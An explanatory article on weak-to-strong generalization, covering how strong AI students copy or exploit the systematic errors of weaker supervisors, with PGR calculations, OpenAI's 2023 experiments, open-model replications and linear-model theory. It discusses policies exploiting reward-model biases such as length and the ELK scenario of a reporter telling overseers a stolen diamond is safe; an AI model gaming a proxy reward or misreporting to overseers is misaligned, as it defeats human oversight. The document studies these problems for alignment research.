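# How strong AI models copy or exploit the predictable errors of weaker supervisors

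## Weak supervisors, strong students and two ways errors pass between them

In weak-to-strong training, a capable AI model, the strong student, learns from the judgments of a less capable weak supervisor, which may be a smaller model or a person. A weak label is any of the supervisor's judgments used as a training target, whether right or wrong. Some weak labels are wrong, and the errors often follow a pattern. The student can learn that pattern along with everything else in the labels. If it is instead trained to produce work the supervisor scores highly, it can end up producing work the supervisor mistakenly likes.

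Normally the better judge trains the worse one. Researchers reverse the roles because they expect a problem with human supervision. Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training reinforces the kind they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run, and training would need those judgments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives nearly the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

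That situation is hard to study directly, because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can measure how well the training went. Researchers instead use an analogous setup in which a small model stands in for the human and a larger model stands in for the system that humans cannot check. They choose tasks with known answers (the ground truth), withhold these answers from the student, and use them for scoring.

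### The three-step experiment

Burns and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows:

1. Take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it a little further, on one task) with ground truth. Then have it label examples it has not seen. Its predictions are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when its labels are correct.

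The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The PGR is 0 when a student only matches its supervisor, 1 when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

A more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. Two stronger vision models, pretrained on unlabeled images, then learned from AlexNet's labels. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. The second student's PGR is lower because its ceiling was further above AlexNet's accuracy. The ratio is also meaningless when there is no gap to recover. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group that repeated the experiment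 with public models, set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them.

### Random and systematic error

An examiner marking school essays may occasionally read the wrong row of the mark sheet and give a good essay a poor mark. This is a random error, because nothing about the essay predicts it. If the examiner also gives long essays more credit than they deserve, that error is systematic, because anyone who knows an essay's length can predict which way its mark will be off.

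The distinction between systematic and random error comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. The same idea applies to weak labels, except that the predictable pattern appears across different inputs rather than across repeated measurements of one thing.

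It matters because more data cures only the random kind. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, worked this out exactly for a simple student, a linear model with *d* coefficients that learns from *n* labeled examples. The supervisor's answers contain a fixed tilt away from the truth plus random noise of variance τ². The student's expected squared error, measured against the true relationship, is then

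B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

where B is the size of the tilt. Put in some numbers: 10 coefficients, noise variance 1 and B = 0.05. With 111 examples the error is 0.15, with 1,011 it is 0.06, and with 10,011 it is 0.051. The noise term heads for zero and the tilt stays where it was. Comparing the student with its supervisor will not expose the problem either, because a student that has absorbed the tilt agrees with the supervisor all the better. Sudjianto and Burakov also tried real data, 231,521 complaints about credit cards, where the task was to predict which ones would end in monetary relief. A student that learned from another model's probabilities finished with the same decision cost as that model. A student that learned from the actual outcomes finished 8% below it.

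However, Li and Cai (2026) showed in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student inherits only the systematic errors it can represent. In their small example, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two imaginary worlds. The student's error depends only on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest error, and is 6 if it can and 3 if it cannot. So supervisor accuracy alone does not determine how good the student will be.

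These are results about linear models, and Li and Cai point out that nonlinear fine-tuning, which is what language models get, breaks their assumptions. Still, they make it easy to see why people conjecture that larger students copy more errors. A more capable student can represent more of the truth, but it can also represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. (The conjecture did not hold up in OpenAI's first measurements, where larger students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's errors.)

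### Copying and exploitation

An examiner's tendency to overrate long essays can spread in two ways. A trainee who learns to mark by studying the examiner's old papers will probably come to overrate long essays too. This is copying, because the trainee reproduces errors that were in the training examples. A pupil who notices that long essays get high marks will start padding. This is exploitation, and the pupil only has to find out what raises the mark, without believing that long essays are any good.

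A reward model is trained to predict which of several responses a judge would prefer. Its score then serves as the training signal for the policy, the model that produces the responses (formally, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people care about, which the score is supposed to measure. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

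A single training pipeline can have both problems, because the reward model is in the trainee's position and the policy is in the pupil's. If human raters overrate long answers, the reward model can copy that preference, and the policy can then exploit it by writing longer answers. Lambert lists length bias among the known complications of RLHF.

Exploiting a supervisor's error can produce far more mistakes than copying it. Suppose the supervisor misjudges one unusual kind of response, which makes up 1% of the examples. A student that copies the error misjudges 1% of similar examples. But a policy optimized against the supervisor's judgments chooses its own responses, so with enough optimization it can produce the misjudged kind every time. Burns and colleagues measured only copying. They trained reward models on weak labels and scored their accuracy, but did not optimize a policy against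 them.

### What copying costs

A hypothetical test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 80 right, and the strong ceiling is 95. The student gives the same answer as the supervisor on 96% of the questions the supervisor got right, which is 76.8 correct answers on average. The rest of the student's score depends on the 20 questions the supervisor got wrong.

If the student copies half of those errors, it gets the other 10 right and scores 86.8%. Its PGR is 6.8/15, or about 0.45. If it copies a fifth, it gets 16 right and scores 92.8%, for a PGR of 12.8/15, or about 0.85. The student recovers nearly twice as much of the gap in the second case, even though the supervisor and the accuracy of its labels are the same.

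| Share of supervisor errors copied | Student accuracy | Student-supervisor agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 96.8% | −0.21 |
| Half | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0.45 |
| A fifth | 92.8% | 80.8% | 0.85 |

The student also gets 3.2 answers wrong that the supervisor had right, so it must correct more than 3.2 of the supervisor's 20 errors to be more accurate overall. Above a copying rate of 84%, it is less accurate than its supervisor.

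Student-supervisor agreement is the share of all test items on which the two give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 80 of 100 items, agreement above 80% means that the student shares at least some of its errors. Burns and colleagues treated this as a sign of copying and found that, after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

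When a question has only two possible answers, a student that gets it wrong after the supervisor did must give the same wrong answer, so the mistake counts as copying whatever caused it. (In a task like choosing a chess move, the student could make a different mistake.) The ceiling model never sees a weak label, yet it gets 5 questions wrong. If 4 of them are among the 20 the supervisor got wrong, which is quite plausible when some questions are hard for everybody, the ceiling model "copies" a fifth of the supervisor's errors. A better model will therefore show less copying simply because it is wrong less often, and the fair comparison for a student is the ceiling model's error rate on those same 20 questions.

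### Two opposed expectations

One view is that a strong model should copy very few of its supervisor's errors because it already knows the task. Burns and colleagues argued that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only needs to bring out that knowledge, not teach it. Some of their evidence fits this view. On many of the seven language tasks they checked, their largest models did about as well with a prompt containing five correctly labeled examples as with fine-tuning. But they cautioned that similar questions had probably appeared in the models' pretraining text. Knowledge that no human ever wrote down might be harder to bring out.

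The opposite expectation is that the student will copy the supervisor's mistakes. The labels are the supervisor's answers, so the student that fits them best predicts what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) argues that when a student learns to match a weak model's output distribution, the optimum of that objective is the weak model itself or something derived from it.

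*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this worry. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery while people watch through a camera. The AI might find a plan that leaves the camera image looking fine even though the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on easy cases where humans are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. The "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. They give identical answers on the easy cases, but when tampering is too clever for people to spot, the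 human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If the human labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters fit them equally well, and it is unclear which one training would find. A single mistake favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues estimated that if the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate in the labels must be significantly below 1 in 10,000. They still saw possible remedies, such as penalizing only answers that a human is confident are wrong. They were deliberately looking for any plausible case in which a training strategy would fail, not predicting that it usually would.

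EleutherAI offers a useful way to compare the two expectations. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the truth. As a rough calculation, suppose there are 10,000 two-way labels and a fifth of them are wrong. A learner that models only the truth has to treat the errors as noise, which takes about 0.72 bits per label to encode, or 7,200 bits (under a kilobyte) in total. An ideal learner would also model the supervisor's mistakes if it could describe them in fewer bits than that. "Overrates long essays" fits easily, but purely random slips do not, because the shortest description of them is a list that takes as many bits as it saves.

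Unlike ideal learners, real students see limited data and train briefly, and a small model's mistakes may be unnatural for them to learn. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the existing explanations of why students beat their supervisors into three groups: the student can represent more, its training includes stronger regularization (a penalty or constraint that discourages close fitting), or training stops before it has fully absorbed the errors. All three depend on the supervisor's errors being harder for the student to learn than the task.

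That may be less true of human supervisors than of small models. Language models pretrain on enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The GPT-4-family students had no comparable practice at predicting a smaller model. Burns and colleagues listed this among the main weaknesses of their analogy and warned that copying may be easier to avoid in their experiments than with human supervisors.

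## OpenAI's 2023 experiment: do larger students copy more errors?

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who set up the three-step experiment, also ran the first test of the conjecture that larger students copy more errors. They used a series of base models (pretrained, with no further training as assistants) that shared GPT-4's architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude across the series. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small member of this series, not GPT-2 itself.

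This experiment remains the main evidence on how copying changes as students get larger, because replications with open models have covered a much narrower range of sizes. It is dated, though, since GPT-4 is several generations old and the peer-reviewed version by Burns and colleagues came out in 2024.

The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned them into yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. For chess, the models had to give the best next move in puzzles from lichess.org. For reward modeling, they had to predict which of two replies to a conversation a human labeler had preferred. These comparisons came from the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

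Plain fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues call "naive," trains the student to match the weak labels without any safeguard against mistakes in them. Students trained this way nearly always outperformed their supervisors, though the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
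| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Stays low |

The chess results look most like copying. In some cases a large student trained on labels from a much weaker supervisor solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no fine-tuning, which had already seen games between fairly strong players during pretraining. Going up in smaller steps, with each model labeling puzzles for the next size up, improved the results, and larger students gained the most.

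### Overfitting to the weak labels

A student that had unlimited weak labels and learned to fit them perfectly would give the supervisor's answer to every question, including the test questions. Its accuracy would equal the supervisor's, and its PGR would be zero. A student can therefore beat its supervisor only by failing to predict some of the supervisor's labels, even though it is trained to predict them.

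On reward modeling, when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against ground truth often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the training data. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising to the end. The decline differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model starts to memorize examples it has seen repeatedly, because these students saw each comparison only once. The student seems to learn the task first and the supervisor's habits later. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical analysis of simple neural networks, describes the same sequence when data is plentiful. The student corrects labels early on, and further training can undo the gain.

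To find out how much this cost, Burns and colleagues checked the students against ground truth throughout training and took each one's best point. On reward modeling, the PGR at that point was about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training. On language tasks it was 15 points higher. (Picking the best of many noisy measurements flatters these figures slightly.)

Finding the peak requires correct answers, so this method can't be used in the cases weak-to-strong training is meant for, where nobody has them. A developer could instead hold back some weak labels and stop training when the student matches those best. On language tasks this recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. That makes sense, because a student that starts to learn the supervisor's errors will match the held-back labels better. Burns and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as stronger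 weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treated fine-tuning as learning a linear function on top of a model's fixed internal features. In their analysis, a student can fit wrong labels in training and still avoid the supervisor's errors on new inputs, as long as those errors do not line up with the student's main features. The student copies the errors that fall in the overlap between what the weak model's main features miss and what the strong model's main features cover, so a smaller overlap means a better student. Their measure of this overlap needs no correct labels, and it tracked student performance in tests that included 52 language models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds that even a student trained to convergence can beat its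 teacher, depending on how many labeled examples it gets. So the drop in accuracy that OpenAI saw probably depends on the particular models and task, and long training may not always cause it.

### Student size and agreement

Students agreed with the supervisor on more questions than it got right, so they had copied some of its errors. Burns and colleagues then compared students of different sizes, separating the test questions the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. On language tasks and reward modeling, larger students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's errors. The trend also held when the researchers used cross-entropy, which takes the models' confidence into account.

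This surprised them, since all the students were trained to match the supervisor and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cited earlier work on knowledge distillation (training one model on another's predictions), which had found that models have difficulty matching each other's predictions even with ample capacity.

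For chess, the paper reports only overall agreement between student and supervisor, which also fell as students grew. This drop is harder to interpret because a larger student can disagree with a mistaken supervisor by choosing a different wrong move. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy hardly changed as students grew, so the growing disagreement did not come from students finding more of the right moves.

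A large student may begin training with far fewer of the supervisor's errors than a small one. It could then pick up errors throughout training and still finish with fewer. This would reconcile the fall in agreement with the overfitting, which was worst when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

### What the trend leaves open

On yes/no questions, a larger student will share fewer of its supervisor's errors simply because it knows more. The fair comparison is with the strong ceiling's error rate on the same questions, which the agreement results do not include.

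This matters because the harm from weak labels could grow with student size even while agreement falls. Here is an example with invented numbers, all for questions that the supervisor got wrong:

| | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after training on ground truth | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong after training on weak labels | 70% | 50% |
| Difference | 20 points | 30 points |

The large student agreed with fewer of the weak supervisor's errors than the small one did (50% against 70%), as in OpenAI's results. But the weak labels harmed the large student more.

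PGR gives an indirect check because it takes the ceiling into account. On language tasks it rose with student size, so larger students did better and also came closer to their own ceilings. On chess it fell, and on reward modeling it was low throughout. The evidence against the conjecture is therefore fairly good for the language tasks, which the models had probably seen in some form during pretraining, but weak for chess and reward modeling.

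Theory points the same way, because it ties a student's gain to its disagreement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) showed that how far a student outperforms its teacher scales with how much the two disagree. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives this type of result as an inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

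Misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term that is zero in the ideal case. If the teacher's error is 5, the misfit is 2 and ε is zero, the student's error is at most 5 − 2 = 3. These analyses often assume that the student can represent the truth. When it can, lower agreement with the teacher and higher accuracy are the same finding, so lower agreement is little evidence of how well the student could have copied the teacher.

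Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to isolating copying. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained them on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. They also trained each student on ground truth, as a ceiling model, and looked at the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. The students trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly and gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. Some of those mistakes may have other causes, since two training runs of one model never agree completely. Goel and colleagues also used OpenAI's added loss term, which discourages copying, so plain fine-tuning might well give a figure above 28.1%. Because they averaged over all 12 pairs, the result does not show how copying changes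 with model size.

Following the supervisor also had benefits. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were correct 42.2% of the time. A student that ignored its supervisor would avoid the supervisor's errors but also lose these correct answers.

Goel and colleagues also wanted to measure how alike two models' mistakes are, which raw agreement does badly. Two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, because that is how often both are right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

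similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they were less similar to the supervisor before training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Goel and colleagues then compared 130 public models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This trend is less hopeful than OpenAI's, but OpenAI compared large students with much smaller supervisors, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar capability from different developers. If supervisors and students both become very capable, the student may be able to correct fewer of the supervisor's errors.

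### Replications with open models

EleutherAI used a single pair of models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It scored them by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. Most runs included a version of OpenAI's added loss term, so they do not exactly replicate plain fine-tuning, though the difference seems to have been small. Students trained with the term did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

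The EleutherAI team also tried to clean up the weak labels. In one experiment, they relabeled the training data with the strong model's own predictions and trained a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. In another, they trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal features, then dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions. Relabeling did not consistently improve results, and filtering did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

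Filtering worked much better for Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, who studied math problems. They used Llama 3 8B to supervise Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B to supervise DeepSeek 67B. Plain fine-tuning gave a PGR of 7% for Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 36% on the harder MATH benchmark. For DeepSeek the figures were 51% and 66%. Shi and colleagues blamed overfitting to wrong answers. To test this, they had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer often enough. Llama's PGR rose to 99% on GSM8K and 113% on MATH. (Above 100%, the student does better than the copy trained on ground truth.)

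That is good evidence that wrong labels caused much of the harm. But the filter catches only errors that the supervisor makes inconsistently. If the supervisor makes the same mistake all ten times, the filter keeps the wrong answer as a confident one. Strict filtering also removes hard questions. The average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and past a certain threshold the students got worse.

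Neither replication can settle the question of size. EleutherAI had one pair of models, and Shi and colleagues had one from each family.

### Why a strong student might not copy

A large model trained on many weak labels need not end up imitating its supervisor, even though it should be able to represent anything a small model can. *Weak to strong generalization* (2025), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, uses Bayesian reasoning to explain why. Suppose a weak model gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. Labels sampled from the model one at a time will look like flips of a fair coin. A strong model with the same two hypotheses cannot reproduce those labels unless it also has a third, that the coin is fair. The essay compares this to video-game emulators, which need far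 more powerful hardware than the consoles they imitate.

When a reader questioned the coin example, the author offered another. Suppose 90% of a weak model's answers are good and 10% are bad. To copy the weak model, the student needs a hypothesis that produces this exact mixture. A student with only the hypotheses "good" and "bad" will settle on "good", which fits the data best. The argument works well for random errors, but a strong student could easily have a simple rule such as "overrate long essays" among its hypotheses.

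For errors that do follow a pattern, the essay relies on *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), which proves that a student can beat its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. In one example, the supervisor labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative, so it mislabels "an incredible waste of money" but correctly labels "a horrible waste of money". A student that treats similar sentences alike cannot copy the mistake on the first without also getting the second wrong. But a student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". Lang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on a pretrained language model's representation of the text, and it did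 better than the rule.

The Alignment Forum essay nevertheless predicts that this protection will eventually fail as the gap between the models grows, at least if there are enough weak labels. Human students often learn to say what the teacher wants to hear, and that doesn't seem to take a huge difference in ability. The essay also suggests that copying would be easier if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by the weak model. It proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence, for instance by doubling the odds that the label is right instead of taking it as certain. The labels' total influence would also need a cap, or the student would still learn to imitate, only more slowly. The essay works out this idea only roughly and does not test it.

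### Models that predict people well

Burns and colleagues thought their trend might not hold for human supervisors, because language models have had far more training in predicting humans. They called this problem "imitation saliency". Larger language models tend to be better at predicting human writing, so a larger student could copy a human supervisor more easily, and the trend could reverse.

The OpenAI researchers also conjectured that if two students are equally good at a task but one is better at imitating the weak supervisor's labels, the better imitator will do worse after plain fine-tuning on those labels. They tested this with artificial error patterns, some easy to imitate and some impossible. For a more realistic test, they suggested having third-graders supervise a strong model.

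Later evidence from a different training method gives some support to the worry. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own outputs and training moves them toward what the teacher would have written. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested when a teacher's errors, such as ending a list too early, pass to the student. A Qwen3 student that never made the teacher's error did not pick it up. A student that already made it in at least 0.11% of its outputs reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 training steps, but one that made it in 0.05% did not. The threshold varied between models, and these were small, specific errors rather than mistakes of judgment. But human writing contains most common human mistakes many times, so a model pretrained on it would probably make many of them often enough to be above such a threshold.

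## Experiments that made the supervisor's errors easy or hard to predict

Burns and colleagues suspected that their large students copied few errors because a small language model's mistakes are hard for other models to imitate. If so, a supervisor that makes the same number of mistakes in a simpler pattern should harm the student's performance more. They tested this in an appendix, mostly by keeping the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

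### A student that can copy its supervisor exactly

The simplest test involved no fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues ran SciQ, a set of science exam questions, through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a list of numbers, or features, for each question. They then trained linear probes on these features. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the total.

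The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first *k* features, while the student could use those and more. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor perfectly by giving the first *k* features the same weights and ignoring the rest. It could also do better, because the extra features hold information about the answers that the supervisor lacked. The supervisor learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labeled 13,000 others for the student.

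The student hardly improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on many more test questions than the supervisor got right, so it was copying errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights. The extra features didn't help, because the supervisor's weights already fit the labels perfectly.

Burns and colleagues then made the errors unpredictable. They took the correct answers and flipped just enough of them at random to match the accuracy of the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. If 30% of the labels are flipped, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar questions are still right, and nothing in a question indicates whether its label was flipped. The student's best guess at each label is therefore the right answer.

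They also combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the noise but kept the supervisor's mistakes.

This combined test shows that a student can have a good PGR even if it copies all of the supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is 75% accurate, the flips lower the accuracy of its labels to 65%, and the strong ceiling is 85%. A student that gets back to 75% has a PGR of 10/20, or 0.5, when measured from the noisy labels, even though it may have copied every one of those errors.

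### Six error patterns with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues next built several sets of weak labels for each of their language datasets. They made each set by flipping enough correct labels to match the accuracy of a particular weak model, so the sets differed only in which labels were flipped. Including the weak model's own labels, this gave six patterns of errors.

| Pattern | Which labels are wrong | What a student must detect to copy the errors |
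|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the small model got wrong | Whatever confuses the small model |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing it could detect |
| Longest prompt | The longest questions, by number of characters | Length |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest questions | Length |
| Ceiling model unsure | The questions on which the strong ceiling model is least confident | How hard the question is |
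| Ceiling model confidently right | The questions that the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | How easy the question is |

The results varied wildly, even though all six sets of labels were equally accurate. Burns and colleagues also followed how often the students agreed with the labels during training:

- With the weak model's errors, there was often an initial period in which the student generalized well, followed by one in which it learned the errors.
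- With the longest-prompt errors, the student started to copy much sooner.
- With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout. It learned what the labels had in common with the truth and never learned the flips.

Arithmetic helps explain why a student tends to pick up its supervisor's errors late in training, and why this doesn't happen with random errors. In ordinary classifier training, each example pulls on the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the answer that contradicts the label. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the student is 99% confident of the right answer on every example. Each correct label then pulls with a strength of 0.01 and each wrong one with 0.99, so the wrong labels together pull about 25 times as hard as the correct ones (0.2 × 0.99 against 0.8 × 0.01). *From Linear to Nonlinear* finds this kind of imbalance in simple neural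 networks, where it can cause the late loss of accuracy described earlier.

When the errors are random, the student can respond only by becoming less confident. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the pulls from the right and wrong labels balance at 80% confidence (0.2 × 0.8 on each side), and the student's answers are still right. When the wrong labels all belong to long questions, the student can reduce its training loss further by reversing its answers on those questions and leaving the others unchanged.

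Burns and colleagues point out that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, and that random noise is very unlike the errors a human supervisor would make. A researcher who simulates a weak supervisor by flipping labels at random will therefore get encouraging results that provide little evidence about how students would learn from real supervisors.

### Writing the supervisor's answer into the question

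In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could then match its supervisor perfectly by repeating the verdict.

| | Plain fine-tuning | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | PGR about 0.2 | PGR about 0.8 |
| Weak label in the prompt | 0.002 (± 0.003) | 0.046 (± 0.108) |

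The confidence loss is an added training term that rewards the student for trusting its own answers when they disagree with the labels. In terms of accuracy, if the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student would normally reach 66% with plain fine-tuning and 84% with the confidence loss. With the weak label in the prompt, it would reach 60.1% and 61.4%, respectively. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, which is why its average has such a wide margin of error.

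This is the best evidence in the appendix that easy imitation causes copying, because so little else changed. The tasks and weak labels were the same, and the student still had its knowledge from pretraining, but adding one sentence wiped out nearly all the gain.

But the test gives little evidence of how much copying to expect in practice, because a student normally has to predict its supervisor's answer, and here the prompt contained it. Burns and colleagues presented the test as an extreme version of their hypothesis.

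### Inherited and filtered error

A simple model of learning accounts for most of these results. Suppose that an essay's quality and length are unrelated, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The essay's true mark depends only on its quality, and differs from the average mark by 3 × quality.

Two supervisors mark the essays. Supervisor A gives 5 × quality + 1 × length, so it greatly exaggerates differences in quality and slightly overrates long essays. Supervisor B gives 4 × quality + 2 × length, which exaggerates quality less and overrates length more. Their mean squared errors are the same:

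- Supervisor A: 2² + 1² = 5
- Supervisor B: 1² + 2² = 5

Suppose each supervisor trains a student that can see quality but not length. The student fits the supervisor's marks as well as it can using quality alone. Because length is unrelated to quality, its effect on the marks looks like random noise and averages out. Supervisor A's student learns 5 × quality and has an error of 4, while supervisor B's learns 4 × quality and has an error of 1.

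| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Student that sees only quality | 4 | 1 |
| Student that sees quality and length | 5 | 5 |

Supervisor B has a worse length bias than the other supervisor, but it is a much better teacher for a student that cannot see length. A student that sees both features does not improve on either supervisor, because it can reproduce their marks exactly.

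Li and Cai prove the general rule for this kind of student. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + floor

The floor is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, because it cannot fully represent the truth. In the essay example the floor is zero. Li and Cai's small example, described earlier, has the same split but a floor of 2, so its students' errors were 6 and 3. The student with an error of 6 is worse than its supervisor. A student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than the floor.

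The probe experiments fit this well. When the supervisor used some of the student's features, the student could represent all of the supervisor's errors and inherited them all. It couldn't represent any of the random flips, and it filtered them out. Writing the weak label into the prompt is like giving the student a new feature equal to the supervisor's answer, so the student can represent every error, however odd.

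The rule also makes precise the conjecture that larger students copy more. If a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, its floor is the same or lower and its inherited error is the same or higher. In the essay table, for example, the student that sees more does worse. A student that can represent everything ends up with exactly its supervisor's error.

OpenAI found the opposite on natural errors, where larger students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. One reason may be that a model doesn't learn everything it can represent in a given training run. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), another analysis of linear regression, finds that the teacher's error passes to the student one-to-one in the part the student has learned and is suppressed in the rest. A large student that has learned only a little from the weak labels may therefore inherit less of the teacher's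 error than its size suggests.

### Choosing a supervisor without correct answers

If students filter out their supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. Li and Cai built an artificial set of supervisors and ranked them both by their own accuracy and by how well their students did. The two rankings agreed fairly well when the errors were spread evenly in all directions (a rank correlation of 0.70), but less when the errors had more structure (0.34). Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors differ this much.

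The student's disagreement with its supervisor, or misfit, looks like a better guide, and it can be measured without correct answers. In the essay example, the student that sees only quality differs from supervisor A by 1 and improves on it by 1, while it differs from supervisor B by 4 and improves on it by 4. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that the gain is at least as large as the misfit if the student can represent the truth and the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also learnable. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the point in that set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.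 The paper therefore suggests choosing the supervisor whose error minus misfit is smallest, though measuring the supervisor's error requires some correct answers.

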